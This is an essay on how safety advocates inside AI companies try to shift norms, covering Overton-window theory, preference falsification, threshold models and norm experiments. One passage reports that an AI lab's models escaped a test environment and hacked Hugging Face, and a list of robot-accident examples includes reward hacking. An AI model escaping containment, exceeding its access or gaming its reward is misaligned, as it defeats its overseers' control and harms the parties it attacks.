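# Changing what counts as acceptable inside AI companies: how safety advocates try to shift norms about whether safety matters and what it means

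## What the Overton window is, and what it means inside an AI company

The Overton window is the range of views or proposals that people in a group can voice without others dismissing or penalising them. The term comes from American state politics, where it described the policies a politician could support and still win elections. People who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence now also apply it to the companies that build the most capable AI systems and the machine-learning researchers around them. Some of those people are trying, from the inside, to change what their colleagues consider reasonable to say or do about safety.

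### Joseph Overton's idea

Joseph Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan. In the mid-1990s he wanted to explain to potential donors how an organisation that neither contests elections nor votes on bills could affect policy, according to the Center's executive vice president in The Detroit News (2025).

He answered by lining up every possible policy on an issue, from the most government control to the least. Lehman (2009), the Center's president, who heard the idea from Overton, adds that Overton drew the line vertically so that nobody would mistake it for left and right. The window is the few neighbouring policies that are politically safe at any given time, and a politician who backs something above or below it risks a hard re-election campaign. Overton died in a plane crash in 2003, and his colleagues later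 named the concept after him. The Center's first published account for general readers was an essay by Russell (2006).

Overton's usual example was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s, as Russell tells it, a politician there could propose small changes to the rules on home schooling, but could not seriously consider charter schools (publicly funded schools that run themselves independently). Over the following years, candidates became able to support charter schools without losing at the polls. The bottom edge of the window rose too, as it became unwise to propose taking away freedoms that parents had gained. So when a window moves, some proposals become safe to voice and others that used to be ordinary become risky.

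Overton's original claim was that politicians choose among policies the public already tolerates. The Mackinac Center describes them as "more followers than they are leaders". Lehman says social change comes first, then political change, then policy, and calls a politician who moves the window "a rare and special case". Overton therefore advised think tanks to try to change public opinion instead of pressing lawmakers for bills they cannot safely back. Rebecca Brown summarises his advice the same way on an Oxford practical ethics blog.

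The Center illustrated this model but offered no test of it, and was using it to explain to funders why it deserved their money. The illustrations also do not always fit the model's order, in which opinion changes before the law does. The Detroit News article cites drunk driving as an example of a shifted window and credits Candace Lightner, who founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980. But according to the same article, Lightner lobbied for a higher drinking age and lower alcohol limits. Opinion was still changing at the time, so the laws may have helped to change it. The vocabulary is still usable, because the range of safe proposals changes over time whether opinion or law moves first.

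### Who works at an AI lab

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known; Meta, xAI, Mistral in France and several Chinese firms also build such models. Capabilities researchers work to make the models more capable. Safety researchers do various kinds of work, including alignment research, in which they try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Product staff turn the models into paid services. Executives decide what to train, when to release it, and how to divide money and computing power among the other groups.

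These people disagree about how serious the risks are. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that figure alongside a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 international experts using the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert judgements. Their median estimates of expected harm clustered around "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe is.

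None of these figures separates out lab staff, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether most staff quietly agree with Hubinger or he is an outlier.

### From voters to a workforce

Voters can remove the politicians Overton described, but in a company, executives hire, promote and dismiss the people whose opinions make up the window. Leaders who shift the window alone, which Lehman called rare, should therefore be fairly common in companies. If the chief executive tells a staff meeting that slowing down is a real option, employees take little risk by repeating it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did something like this in September 2026, according to two people who attended. They told reporters he had said the company was willing to slow development alongside rival labs.

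But executives also work within an Overton window. The Irish Times describes OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing to sell shares to the public, worried that agreeing to slow down might break competition law, and aware that Chinese firms are close behind. Staff also have some leverage over executives because they can leave.

An employee who strays outside the window can lose a salary and sometimes a large holding of shares, whereas a politician loses votes. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, records public disputes at OpenAI over non-disparagement clauses (promises not to criticise the company) and over terms that let it take back equity. Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. At Meta, by contrast, a former director of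 public policy, Sarah Wynn-Williams, faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach of such an agreement. Her dispute concerned a memoir, not AI safety, but Meta's AI researchers can read about the penalty in the news.

Secrecy also makes opinion inside a lab harder to observe than public opinion, which polls and elections can measure. Lab employees talk to one another in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, so a lab has at least two windows, one for what people can say to colleagues and one for what they can say to the world. When Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly in September 2026 and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, a colleague wrote that he had taken "the group chat public".

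Outsiders have trouble telling even whether a company has punished someone for dissent. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, and gave sexual discrimination as its reason. Those facts don't show whether her opposition played any part. The Future of Life Institute proposes a more direct measure, an anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its entries on the reporting culture of nine companies cite no such survey.

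### What window pushing is

Window pushing means deliberately trying to shift what members of a group can say or propose. The term is not established. "Overton-window-pushing" appears occasionally in forum comments, but people in the field mostly talk about shifting or opening the Overton window. For example, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Leong (2026) wrote in *What should the EA community be doing now* that his impression was that the hack had "blown the Overton Window right open". He was writing for the effective altruism movement, where AI risk has long been a major cause.

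That was an accident. Window pushing is deliberate, though it includes making use of an opening that an accident has left. It also differs from winning an argument. A researcher who persuades her manager to postpone one release has moved the window only if the next person finds it easier to ask for a postponement. Her audience is her own colleagues and managers, while a lobbyist's is legislators or officials.

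### Changed minds, freer speech and new duties

"The window has moved" can refer to three different events, and they call for different evidence.

People may change their minds. Coxon said incidents such as the Hugging Face hack had sharpened his fear that models were developing faster than companies could control them. Researchers would need to question employees privately, more than once, and compare the answers to find out whether a whole workforce had come to share that fear.

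People may also become free to say what they already thought. At least one Anthropic employee understood the reaction to Coxon this way: "It's what we've all been saying." Two months earlier, staff of several labs had signed a public statement calling for tools to slow the development of automated AI research. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who now works at another lab, commented beside his signature that it "helps establish common knowledge". Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on, and a list of signatures can create it without changing anyone's opinion about AI.

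The list also shows the limits of that freedom. When the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied it in *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, 267 of its 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Some may have had private reasons for withholding their names, but the obvious reason is fear of a penalty.

Finally, people may become obliged to act. Talk is an unreliable measure of progress here, because in 2026 a pause became easier to discuss while companies' commitments to pause got weaker. In the first half of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause, but these endorsements were heavily conditional on other companies and countries stopping too. The Future of Life Institute, which reported the endorsements, also found that all three companies and Meta had weakened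 or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line.

Fortune reported that by September, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they carried out investigations, partly in response to staff concern. These steps went beyond talk, but whether pausing is an obligation depends on what the companies do next time, when there is less press attention.

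### How much safety counts, and what counts as safety

A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group should act, which they maintain by approving or disapproving of one another's behavior. Safety advocates in AI companies are trying to change two norms. The norm about priority sets how much weight safety must get against speed, capability and revenue. The norm about meaning sets which problems and which work count as "safety".

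Differences over what safety means are easy to miss because everyone uses the same word. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies about their safety teams, it asked them to separate immediate product safety from forward-looking research. Product safety is work that stops a deployed model from producing harmful, illegal or embarrassing output, for instance by blocking users' tricks for getting around its rules. Forward-looking research includes interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model. The Chinese company Z.ai listed one team, a Safety Center of ten or more technical staff whose scope was product safety. Anthropic listed groups for alignment and interpretability as well as for safeguards. Executives at both companies could promise to put safety first, and keep that promise, while funding quite different work.

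A company can therefore give safety a higher priority while narrowing what it means. Spending more on filtering offensive answers would count as progress on whether safety matters, but someone worried about losing control of a future system might not see it as progress.

### "We should delay this launch"

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on Monday, but the team testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon needs another two weeks. Someone on the team thinks the lab should delay the launch to finish the test. What happens next depends on where that idea falls in relation to the Overton window.

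If it is unsayable, an observer in the launch meeting sees no sign of it, though two engineers may say it to each other over lunch. If one of them does say it in the meeting, a colleague makes a joke, someone changes the subject, and she isn't invited to the next meeting. The company releases the model on Monday without waiting for the test result.

Once the proposal is tolerated, she can make it without anyone holding it against her. People hear her out and the manager thanks her, but the model still goes out on Monday. People are freer to speak, but no one has a new obligation. Counting remarks about safety would therefore suggest a great change in the company's culture, even though release dates had not changed.

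The proposal is expected when the person who wants to release without the result has to give a reason, rather than the person making the proposal. Colleagues also think less of a safety lead who fails to bring it up. Some launches are delayed, while others go ahead with an executive's written reasons.

At the last stage, a rule requires the company to hold the model back until the test result is in, and somebody who does not answer to the product team can enforce it. "Let's ship it and finish the test afterwards" is now the risky thing to say, much as restricting home schooling became risky in Michigan. The meeting is quiet again because nobody needs to argue for a delay, so a visitor could mistake this company for the one where nobody could suggest a delay. The visitor can tell them apart by checking whether the test report is dated before the release.

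Real companies are hard to place on this scale. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the risks of new models. It also finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. A rule that the chief executive can waive seems closer to "expected" than to "required". "Launch" is also ambiguous, because a lab could require a test before customers get a model but not before its own employees do. OpenAI told the Institute that, for the model covered by the survey, outside testers finished their safety tests only after the model was in broad use within the company.

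The engineer can also lose the argument over what counts as safety work. Her manager may agree that safety tests come before release dates, but tell her that her work is a research project rather than a safety test.

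## How a group's sense of what is acceptable changes

Two engineers may agree over lunch that a launch should wait, yet say nothing in the launch meeting. Their silence makes sense if each expects no support in the room, and it gives everyone else there a reason to expect none either. Social scientists have studied why people stay silent in this way and what leads them to speak, mostly in revolutions, riots and neighbourhoods. None of the evidence in this section comes from AI companies, where managers can fire the first person to speak, so how much of it applies to a lab is a matter of judgement.

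### Hiding what one thinks

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) tries to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977 a CIA study concluded that the Shah of Iran's position was very secure. He fled 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, was still telling close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran argued that many Iranians had been hiding their opposition. He calls this preference falsification, which means expressing a preference in public that differs from the one you would express in a secret ballot. He told the magazine Persuasion that such events would not surprise anyone if people's preferences were visible.

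In his model, each person weighs reputation and integrity before taking a side. Reputation means the rewards and punishments that other people hand out, and a side with more supporters can reward them better. Integrity matters because professing something you don't believe is uncomfortable. Let x be a person's private position on a scale from 0 (keep the present order) to 1 (replace it), and y the position she takes in public. She chooses the y that maximizes R(y) + N(y, x), where R is the benefit to her reputation and N is the benefit of honesty, which shrinks as y moves away from x. The sum leaves out the merits of the outcome because one citizen's voice hardly affects the outcome. She changes sides when she expects enough people to be on the other side, and the people with the strongest private convictions change first.

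The balance depends on what people privately want, what they gain or lose by saying it, and how many others they expect to say it. Kuran found that a change in private opinion can't set off a revolution by itself. In one of his examples, a fifth of the population privately holds the most extreme view in favour of change, but nobody voices it because each of them expects to stand alone. If people came to expect more than 15 per cent of the public to side openly with the opposition, the most discontented would speak out, the slightly less discontented would follow, and so on until everyone had changed sides. In another example, private opinion and incentives both favour the government, and no rise in expected support for the opposition would be enough to start a revolution.

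An advocate inside a lab could therefore argue successfully about the risks for years without changing what happens in meetings. Even if she persuaded half the staff, they might all stay quiet. She might get further by having a respected manager thank a dissenter in front of the team, or by showing her colleagues how many of them already agree. But if the company reliably punishes dissent, showing them how many agree may have no effect.

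In Kuran's model, citizens ignore their own effect on events because it is negligible. A senior researcher at an AI lab may be able to delay a launch alone if the company would struggle to replace her, which gives her a reason to speak that those citizens lack. Kuran does give some people more influence than others, such as an army lieutenant in the capital over a peasant in a remote region, but he assumes that even the most influential individual has little effect.

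The theory is hard to test because private preferences are invisible until people reveal them, so after any sudden change someone can say that the discontent was there all along. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applied the theory to the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989, drawing on opinion surveys that included some conducted by the governments themselves. Cascades are also rare, and *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019) used computer simulations to examine what makes them more or less likely. Kuran's theory does not imply that a quiet lab must be full of hidden worry, since most people there may think the launch is fine.

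### Mistaking silence for agreement

When many people hide the same view, each of them sees colleagues who seem content. This can produce pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that the others do not. The psychologist Richard Schanck introduced the term in 1932.

Pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification often occur together, but not always. Staff at a lab may know that their colleagues are worried but keep quiet because a vice-president sets their bonuses. They are falsifying their preferences without misjudging their colleagues, so they would learn nothing new from a survey of staff opinion. Such a survey would help only where people have misjudged what their colleagues think.

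How they learn the result also matters. Suppose 80 of a lab's 100 employees privately favour delaying a launch, and the personnel department emails that figure to each employee separately. Everyone now knows the figure, but no one knows that the other 99 received the same email, so each may still expect the rest to stay quiet in the launch meeting. If the department instead shows the figure on a screen in front of the whole company, everyone can see that everyone else has seen it. The figure is then common knowledge, and an engineer who speaks up for a delay can count on her colleagues knowing that she is in the majority. A public list of signatures, such as the one lab staff published in July 2026, creates common knowledge in the same way.

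The communist government of Czechoslovakia polled its citizens but kept the findings from them. *Now out of Never* says in a note that every issue of the government's bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder to researchers that it was not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances". A company that surveys its employees and shows the results only to executives leaves its staff in a similar position.

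Publishing survey results can also backfire, and an advocate who asks for a survey can't be sure what it will find. If it shows that only 8 in 100 employees want a delay, the few who were about to speak learn that they really are in a small minority.

### Counting thresholds

People differ in how many others they need to see acting before they will act too. The sociologist Mark Granovetter called this number, or share of the group, a person's threshold. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) showed that differences in thresholds can matter more than what the average member of a group wants. His running example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover any choice between two options whose drawbacks depend on how many others choose them, including whether to strike. It also applies to speaking up in a company if colleagues can see who has spoken.

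In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 speaks without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 has now seen one speaker, so she speaks. That makes two, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all 100 have spoken.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person to speak still does so, but everyone else is waiting for at least two speakers, so no one joins in. The two groups are almost identical, yet an observer would probably describe one as a staff in revolt and the other as a contented staff with a single malcontent. Granovetter warned that you can't work out what individuals want from what the group does.

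In general, if F(r) is the share of the group whose threshold is r or lower, and a share r has spoken so far, F(r) will have spoken by the next step. The share who have spoken stops growing when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been met has already spoken. If several values of r satisfy this equation, a group that starts in silence stops at the lowest.

A less tidy example is closer to what one might find in a lab. Suppose that out of 100 employees:

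- 5 will speak regardless
- 10 will speak once 5 per cent have
- 15 are waiting for 20 per cent
- 30 are waiting for 30 per cent
- 40 will never speak.

The first 5 people to speak bring in the next 10, and the spread stops at 15 per cent. If something then lowers five people's thresholds from 20 to 15 per cent, they join and bring the total to 20. The ten who were still waiting for 20 per cent then speak, which makes 30, and so do the thirty who were waiting for 30. The total settles at 60 per cent. A slight increase in five people's willingness to speak has quadrupled the number of speakers, although 40 employees remain silent.

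Granovetter found similar jumps when thresholds follow a bell curve. In a group of 100 with an average threshold of 25, at most about six people join in as long as the standard deviation (how widely thresholds spread around the average) stays below roughly 12.2. Just above that value, nearly everybody joins. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit him with shifting attention from the average level of interest in collective action to its distribution. A poll of average concern about AI risk at a lab would therefore be little help in predicting whether anyone will speak up.

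The perfect chain from 0 to 99 also breaks easily. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. Just over half of them would produce one rioter or none, because they had nobody with a threshold of 0 or nobody with a threshold of 1. Two labs with equally worried workforces could therefore behave very differently by chance. Granovetter also let people give extra weight to their friends. In his example, a man with a threshold of 50 per cent sees that 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined, which is not enough. But 15 of his 20 friends in the crowd have joined. If each friend counts double, he perceives 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins too.

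In a company, a manager's influence may count for far more than double, whether it encourages or discourages speaking up. Managers can also dismiss people, which the simple model leaves out. If they dismiss the employee with threshold 0 before the employee with threshold 1 has decided whether to speak, the second employee sees nobody speaking and has a reason to be more careful. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it. By the same reasoning, lab employees whose shares or visas depend on their jobs should need more people to speak up first than colleagues who could easily leave.

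### How large a minority has to be

Thresholds are hard to measure, but researchers can vary the number of people who push for a change and see when the others follow. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, did this with 194 people recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random within their group and showed both partners the same face. Each partner typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own choice and their partner's, and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

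The researchers then introduced confederates, people secretly working for them, who kept pushing a different name. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the total, and all five attempts failed. Some participants switched but tended to switch back, and by the final round only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants on average were using the new name. In the other five groups, where confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, most of the ordinary participants adopted it. In one pair of groups, the group that adopted the new name had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

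With only ten groups, the experiment is better evidence that a tipping point can exist than of where it lies. It does not establish that a quarter of a lab's staff could change its norms. The paper does not treat 25 per cent as a universal figure, and it mentions earlier estimates that range from 10 to 40 per cent. Damon Centola has nonetheless encouraged broader readings, telling Research Live's *Tip the balance* that companies could eliminate sexism from office culture "if only a few more people join the cause".

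The participants also had no reason to prefer one name over another, since they only wanted to match their partners. A launch delay costs money and disappoints customers, so people have reasons to resist it even if a growing share of their colleagues supports it. The researchers did simulate people with a bias towards the established convention and found that the minority needed to be only slightly larger. But this result came from a simulation, which did not include managers. In the experiment itself, the confederates could not be expelled and did not risk their careers by promoting a different name.

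The result fits the norm about meaning better than the norm about priority. Colleagues need to use the word "safety" in the same way to work together, so its meaning is partly a matter of coordination. A group that consistently uses it to include the loss of control over future systems might get others to do the same, much as the confederates did with the names. But the group's share of the staff may shrink if the lab grows fast. If 250 employees out of 1,000 use the word in the wider sense and the company hires another 1,000 who don't, their share falls to 12.5 per cent without anyone having changed their mind. Some advocates hope that a dozen respected employees could shift a whole lab. Twelve people are far too few to do that by numbers alone, so it would have to happen through their standing.

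### Telling people what their neighbours think

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested whether correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think (pluralistic ignorance) changes how they act. In October 2017 they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters underestimated how many others in the room had agreed.

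The researchers then showed half the men, chosen at random, the true figures for their session. Afterwards every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who had seen the figures, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who had not. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support, as one would expect if correcting their beliefs caused it.

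Three to five months later the researchers telephoned the men again and reached about three-quarters of them. In the group that had seen the figures, 16 per cent said their wives had applied for a job outside the home and 6 per cent said their wives had interviewed for one, compared with 6 and 1 per cent in the other group. Employment did not rise by a statistically significant amount, though the sample was too small to rule out an effect. In a separate experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between a job done from home and a better-paid version of the same job outside it. Telling them about men's actual views raised the share who chose the outside job from 18 to 33 per cent.

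Of the experiments discussed here, this one is probably the most useful to a lab's safety advocates, since a company could copy it cheaply. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *shaping gender norms* suggests that employers experiment with how they share the results of staff attitude surveys, but cautions that the effect on behaviour at work needs more research. The experiment also shows that a credible survey takes care to design. Bursztyn and his coauthors turned every other chair around so that neighbours could not read each other's answers, and arranged the data so that nobody held both a man's name and his responses. Employees may not trust their own personnel department to keep their answers as private.

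The men in the Riyadh hotel feared their neighbours' disapproval. Once they learned it was unlikely, they could act, because Saudi husbands usually had the final word on whether their wives worked. An engineer at an AI lab can't delay a launch herself, even if she learns that 87 per cent of her colleagues favour a delay. Learning the figure will help her speak up if she was silent for fear of her colleagues' ridicule, but if she feared her director, it will help only if it also changes what the director dares to do.

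Whether people misjudge their peers' views also depends on the question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* put two of the original questions to students at a university in Riyadh and largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working. When it asked how women's jobs affect their families, the pattern was markedly different. Similarly, people at a lab might nearly all agree that "safety should come first" but underestimate how widely their colleagues agree, while being split on postponing a particular release and aware of the split.

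### Whether radicals help moderates

Advocates of window pushing often assume that an extreme position makes a moderate one look more acceptable. Researchers on social movements call this a positive radical flank effect. In a negative radical flank effect, the extreme group makes the whole movement look unreasonable. Results from studies of real movements are inconsistent, partly because groups sometimes turn radical in response to the moderates' success, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect.

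*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate one, whose description was always the same. The researchers independently varied whether the first group's agenda and tactics were moderate or radical. In the climate experiment, the moderate agenda was to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years, and the radical one was to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Moderate tactics included peaceful marches, while radical tactics included damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

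Radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment, and from 5.01 to 5.25, on a different scale, in an earlier experiment about animal rights. The moderates seemed less extreme next to people who threw stones, and participants identified with them more. A radical agenda did not significantly raise support for the moderates in either experiment, and it lowered support for the group that held it. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group was 4.46 when it wanted better conditions on farms and 2.53 when it wanted people to stop eating animals.

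These experiments give little support to using a bold demand to make a modest one look reasonable, because a demand is an agenda, and the effect came from behaviour that many people find objectionable. A lab employee who copied that behaviour would be fired. The effect was also small, and Simpson and colleagues point out that their design may have favoured it, since participants met the two groups in quick succession and the contrast was fresh. The participants were members of the public reading about strangers. Colleagues in a company know the people involved and may think of them all as "the safety people", in which case one person's reputation would more easily affect the others'.

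### Bold demands and small steps

The experiments on radical flanks measured support for groups, so they don't settle whether bold demands make modest ones look reasonable. Political scientists have also run survey experiments on support for policies, and in those, extreme proposals made mainstream policies on the same side look more centrist and gain support. A request in a launch meeting is more like a policy than a campaign group, so these results are some evidence for the effect. But they come from voters, who can't punish whoever made the demand.

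A second argument for boldness is that if many people privately want a pause and are hiding it, someone who demands one openly shows the others that they aren't alone. This is Kuran's mechanism, and it could work even if the demand doesn't make other proposals look milder. But in a group where people really do think a pause is absurd, there are no hidden supporters to reach, and the person demanding one will just look foolish.

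Some people who work on AI policy think safety advocates rely too much on the metaphor of the Overton window. They think it makes advocates forget that a radical proposal can narrow the range of ideas people take seriously, rather than just shift it or leave it unchanged. Legislators and their staff have little time and judge unfamiliar ideas by the credibility of whoever brings them, so one proposal that sounds unhinged may lead them to dismiss its author's allies as well. These critics prefer small steps because they think each one is useful in itself, is hard to reverse, and makes the next request smaller. They point to the reporting rules for large AI models in the 2023 US executive order, which gave a government office authority and experience to build on.

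Both camps cite a 2023 *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. Some policy people say they have heard the article mentioned in ways that made milder regulation seem sensible, and also cited as proof that people who worry about AI are not worth listening to.

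One argument for bold demands comes from an advocate who asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings. The advocate said that none had complained about radical ideas, and that they disliked visitors who were uninformed, rude or vague about what they wanted. But people may be polite about radical ideas to someone who holds them, and a radical proposal takes more skill to explain well.

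Another reply is that making a proposal moderate doesn't guarantee its acceptance. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols and undergo yearly audits. AI companies fought this moderate bill anyway, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Its failure doesn't show that a bolder bill would have passed.

A third reply is that a modest request can make the danger seem easier to handle than it is. Asking companies to file safety reports suggests that reports can handle the danger. Similarly, an engineer at a lab who asks for two more weeks of testing, because that is all she can get, may teach her colleagues that safety means two weeks of testing. She would have made safety slightly more of a priority but entrenched the wrong norm about what it means.

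The claim that small steps are hard to reverse also looks weaker than it did. Donald Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Companies can undo their own policies even more easily, and several labs have already weakened or dropped pledges to pause. A small step inside a lab probably lasts longer if it creates something people would miss, such as a testing team with its own budget, than if it only adds a sentence to a policy document.

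In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore offers the recent history of the pause proposal as encouragement. She writes that when she began organising the campaign group PauseAI US, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her a pause was all but impossible, technically and politically. Barely three years later, she saw the idea "zooming through the Overton window". The change is real, but AI systems also became far more capable in those years and caused some alarming incidents, so it is difficult to say how much of the change the campaigners caused.

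If bold and modest advocates do divide the work between them, they can do so more easily when the bold ones are outside the company and the modest ones inside. An engineer who asks for a halt to all training in March can't present herself as the moderate alternative when she asks for two more weeks of testing in April. If protesters outside the company make the bold demand instead, her own request may look mild. But this works only while her managers see her as separate from the protesters. If they come to believe that she is working with the protesters, she may have to answer for that demand as well as her own.

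## How AI risk became a respectable subject in machine-learning research

An engineer at an AI lab answers to her managers, but her career also depends on her reputation among other machine-learning researchers. She probably trained in a university machine-learning group, she may publish at the same conferences as academics, and her next employer will care what other researchers think of her. If they regard talk of dangerous AI as science fiction, she has a reason to avoid the subject, whatever her company's policy is.

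David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently academics dismissed alignment, and the people worried about existential risk (human extinction or something as permanent), as "very fringe". The subject had awkward origins in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago, worked outside universities and drew in many future researchers with a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. Machine-learning researchers also remembered the "AI winters", when funding and reputation collapsed after their predecessors had promised too much. Talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, sounded to them like the same overpromising.

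### Turning a fear into a research topic

In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on research priorities. It called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document listed topics for study, from the legal liability of self-driving cars to the control of much more capable machines. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed, but inside the field the signatures of researchers such as Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun mattered more.

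The letter was meant to make it normal for AI researchers to treat safety as part of their discipline. It did not mention extinction, so LeCun, who has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover, could sign it without contradicting himself. Musk also gave the Institute $10 million for research grants, so academics could now bring money into their departments by working on safety.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" followed in June 2016. Its six authors came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and John Schulman. They defined accidents as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design, and they explained five kinds with the example of a cleaning robot:

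- It knocks over a vase because going straight through is faster (negative side effects).
- Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it shuts its eyes (reward hacking).
- It has to learn which stray objects are rubbish without asking its owner about each one (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
- It learned to clean offices and behaves dangerously in a factory (distributional shift).

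A doctoral student could run experiments on any of these problems with the equipment she already had. She could also write her thesis without mentioning superintelligence, since "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that extreme scenarios were unnecessary for a productive discussion of accidents and tended to make it vague. This made safety work respectable by separating it from the fear that had motivated some of the people doing it. But a researcher could now work on safety for years while still finding that fear ridiculous, and some advocates later complained that "alignment research" had lost its meaning.

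In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects and its possible effects on society, good or bad. Theorists could satisfy the rule by explaining that the question did not apply to their work. The rule did not single out loss of control over AI, so a paragraph about biased training data was enough. The next year the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist on which authors indicate whether they have discussed possible harms. Such rules can produce thousands of dutiful paragraphs without changing anyone's opinion, but they protect junior authors who want to write about harm from looking eccentric.

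### Bensinger's brick

By 2022 a researcher could study reward hacking openly, but it was harder to say that AI might kill everyone. That June, Rob Bensinger of MIRI joined an argument on Twitter about why people at AI labs kept building systems that might be catastrophic. One participant thought most of them were unaware of the risks. Another replied that it is hard to convince people of something when their salary depends on not understanding it. Bensinger thought salaries were only a small part of the explanation. He argued that researchers could say far more about AGI than they did without coming close to losing their jobs, and that many could get other good jobs.

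Bensinger thought the main obstacle was people's nervousness about whether their private views fell inside the Overton window. A researcher who becomes worried usually doesn't tell her colleagues, because she might sound like a crank or seem to be attacking the field. She also has few examples to follow, since scientists rarely hold back research because of its distant consequences. As a result, colleagues are very slow to learn that someone has changed her mind. Bensinger was describing pluralistic ignorance, and he wanted people to "throw a brick through the Overton window" by saying in public what they thought in private.

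He took his example from Yudkowsky. In 2014, Hawking wrote a careful article about the danger of AI, and little happened. Then Musk tweeted about *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and said building AGI was like "summoning the demon", and people began to discuss the subject openly. On this account, readers inferred from Hawking's sober tone that they had to be careful with the subject, whereas Musk talked as if the danger were obvious.

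One reader objected that the example could support the opposite lesson, because Musk was reacting to a scholarly book from a university press, the sort of respectable work that bluntness was supposed to outdo. Bensinger, who had watched these events from inside MIRI, maintained that Hawking's article had a negligible effect. But he agreed that the book had been extremely important and conceded that its success was some evidence against Musk's approach. He added that the book was academic only in tone and its contents were stranger than most later introductions to the subject.

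A former researcher at a big technology company's AI lab had a different objection. Colleagues there had seen raising the dangers of AGI, even over lunch, as distracting, rude and low in status. The researcher doubted that better or franker arguments would help, because engineers mostly learn which moral problems are their responsibility from what their peers reward and punish. Fairness had become part of the job in that way, and AI risk might too if people whom engineers already admired took it up. Other readers feared that this would make AI risk part of the culture war.

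Some people found the case for AI risk weak, and suspected that it looked strong within the safety community because the people who joined were the ones who found it convincing. If they were right, speaking bluntly about the risk would have reached few people who privately agreed.

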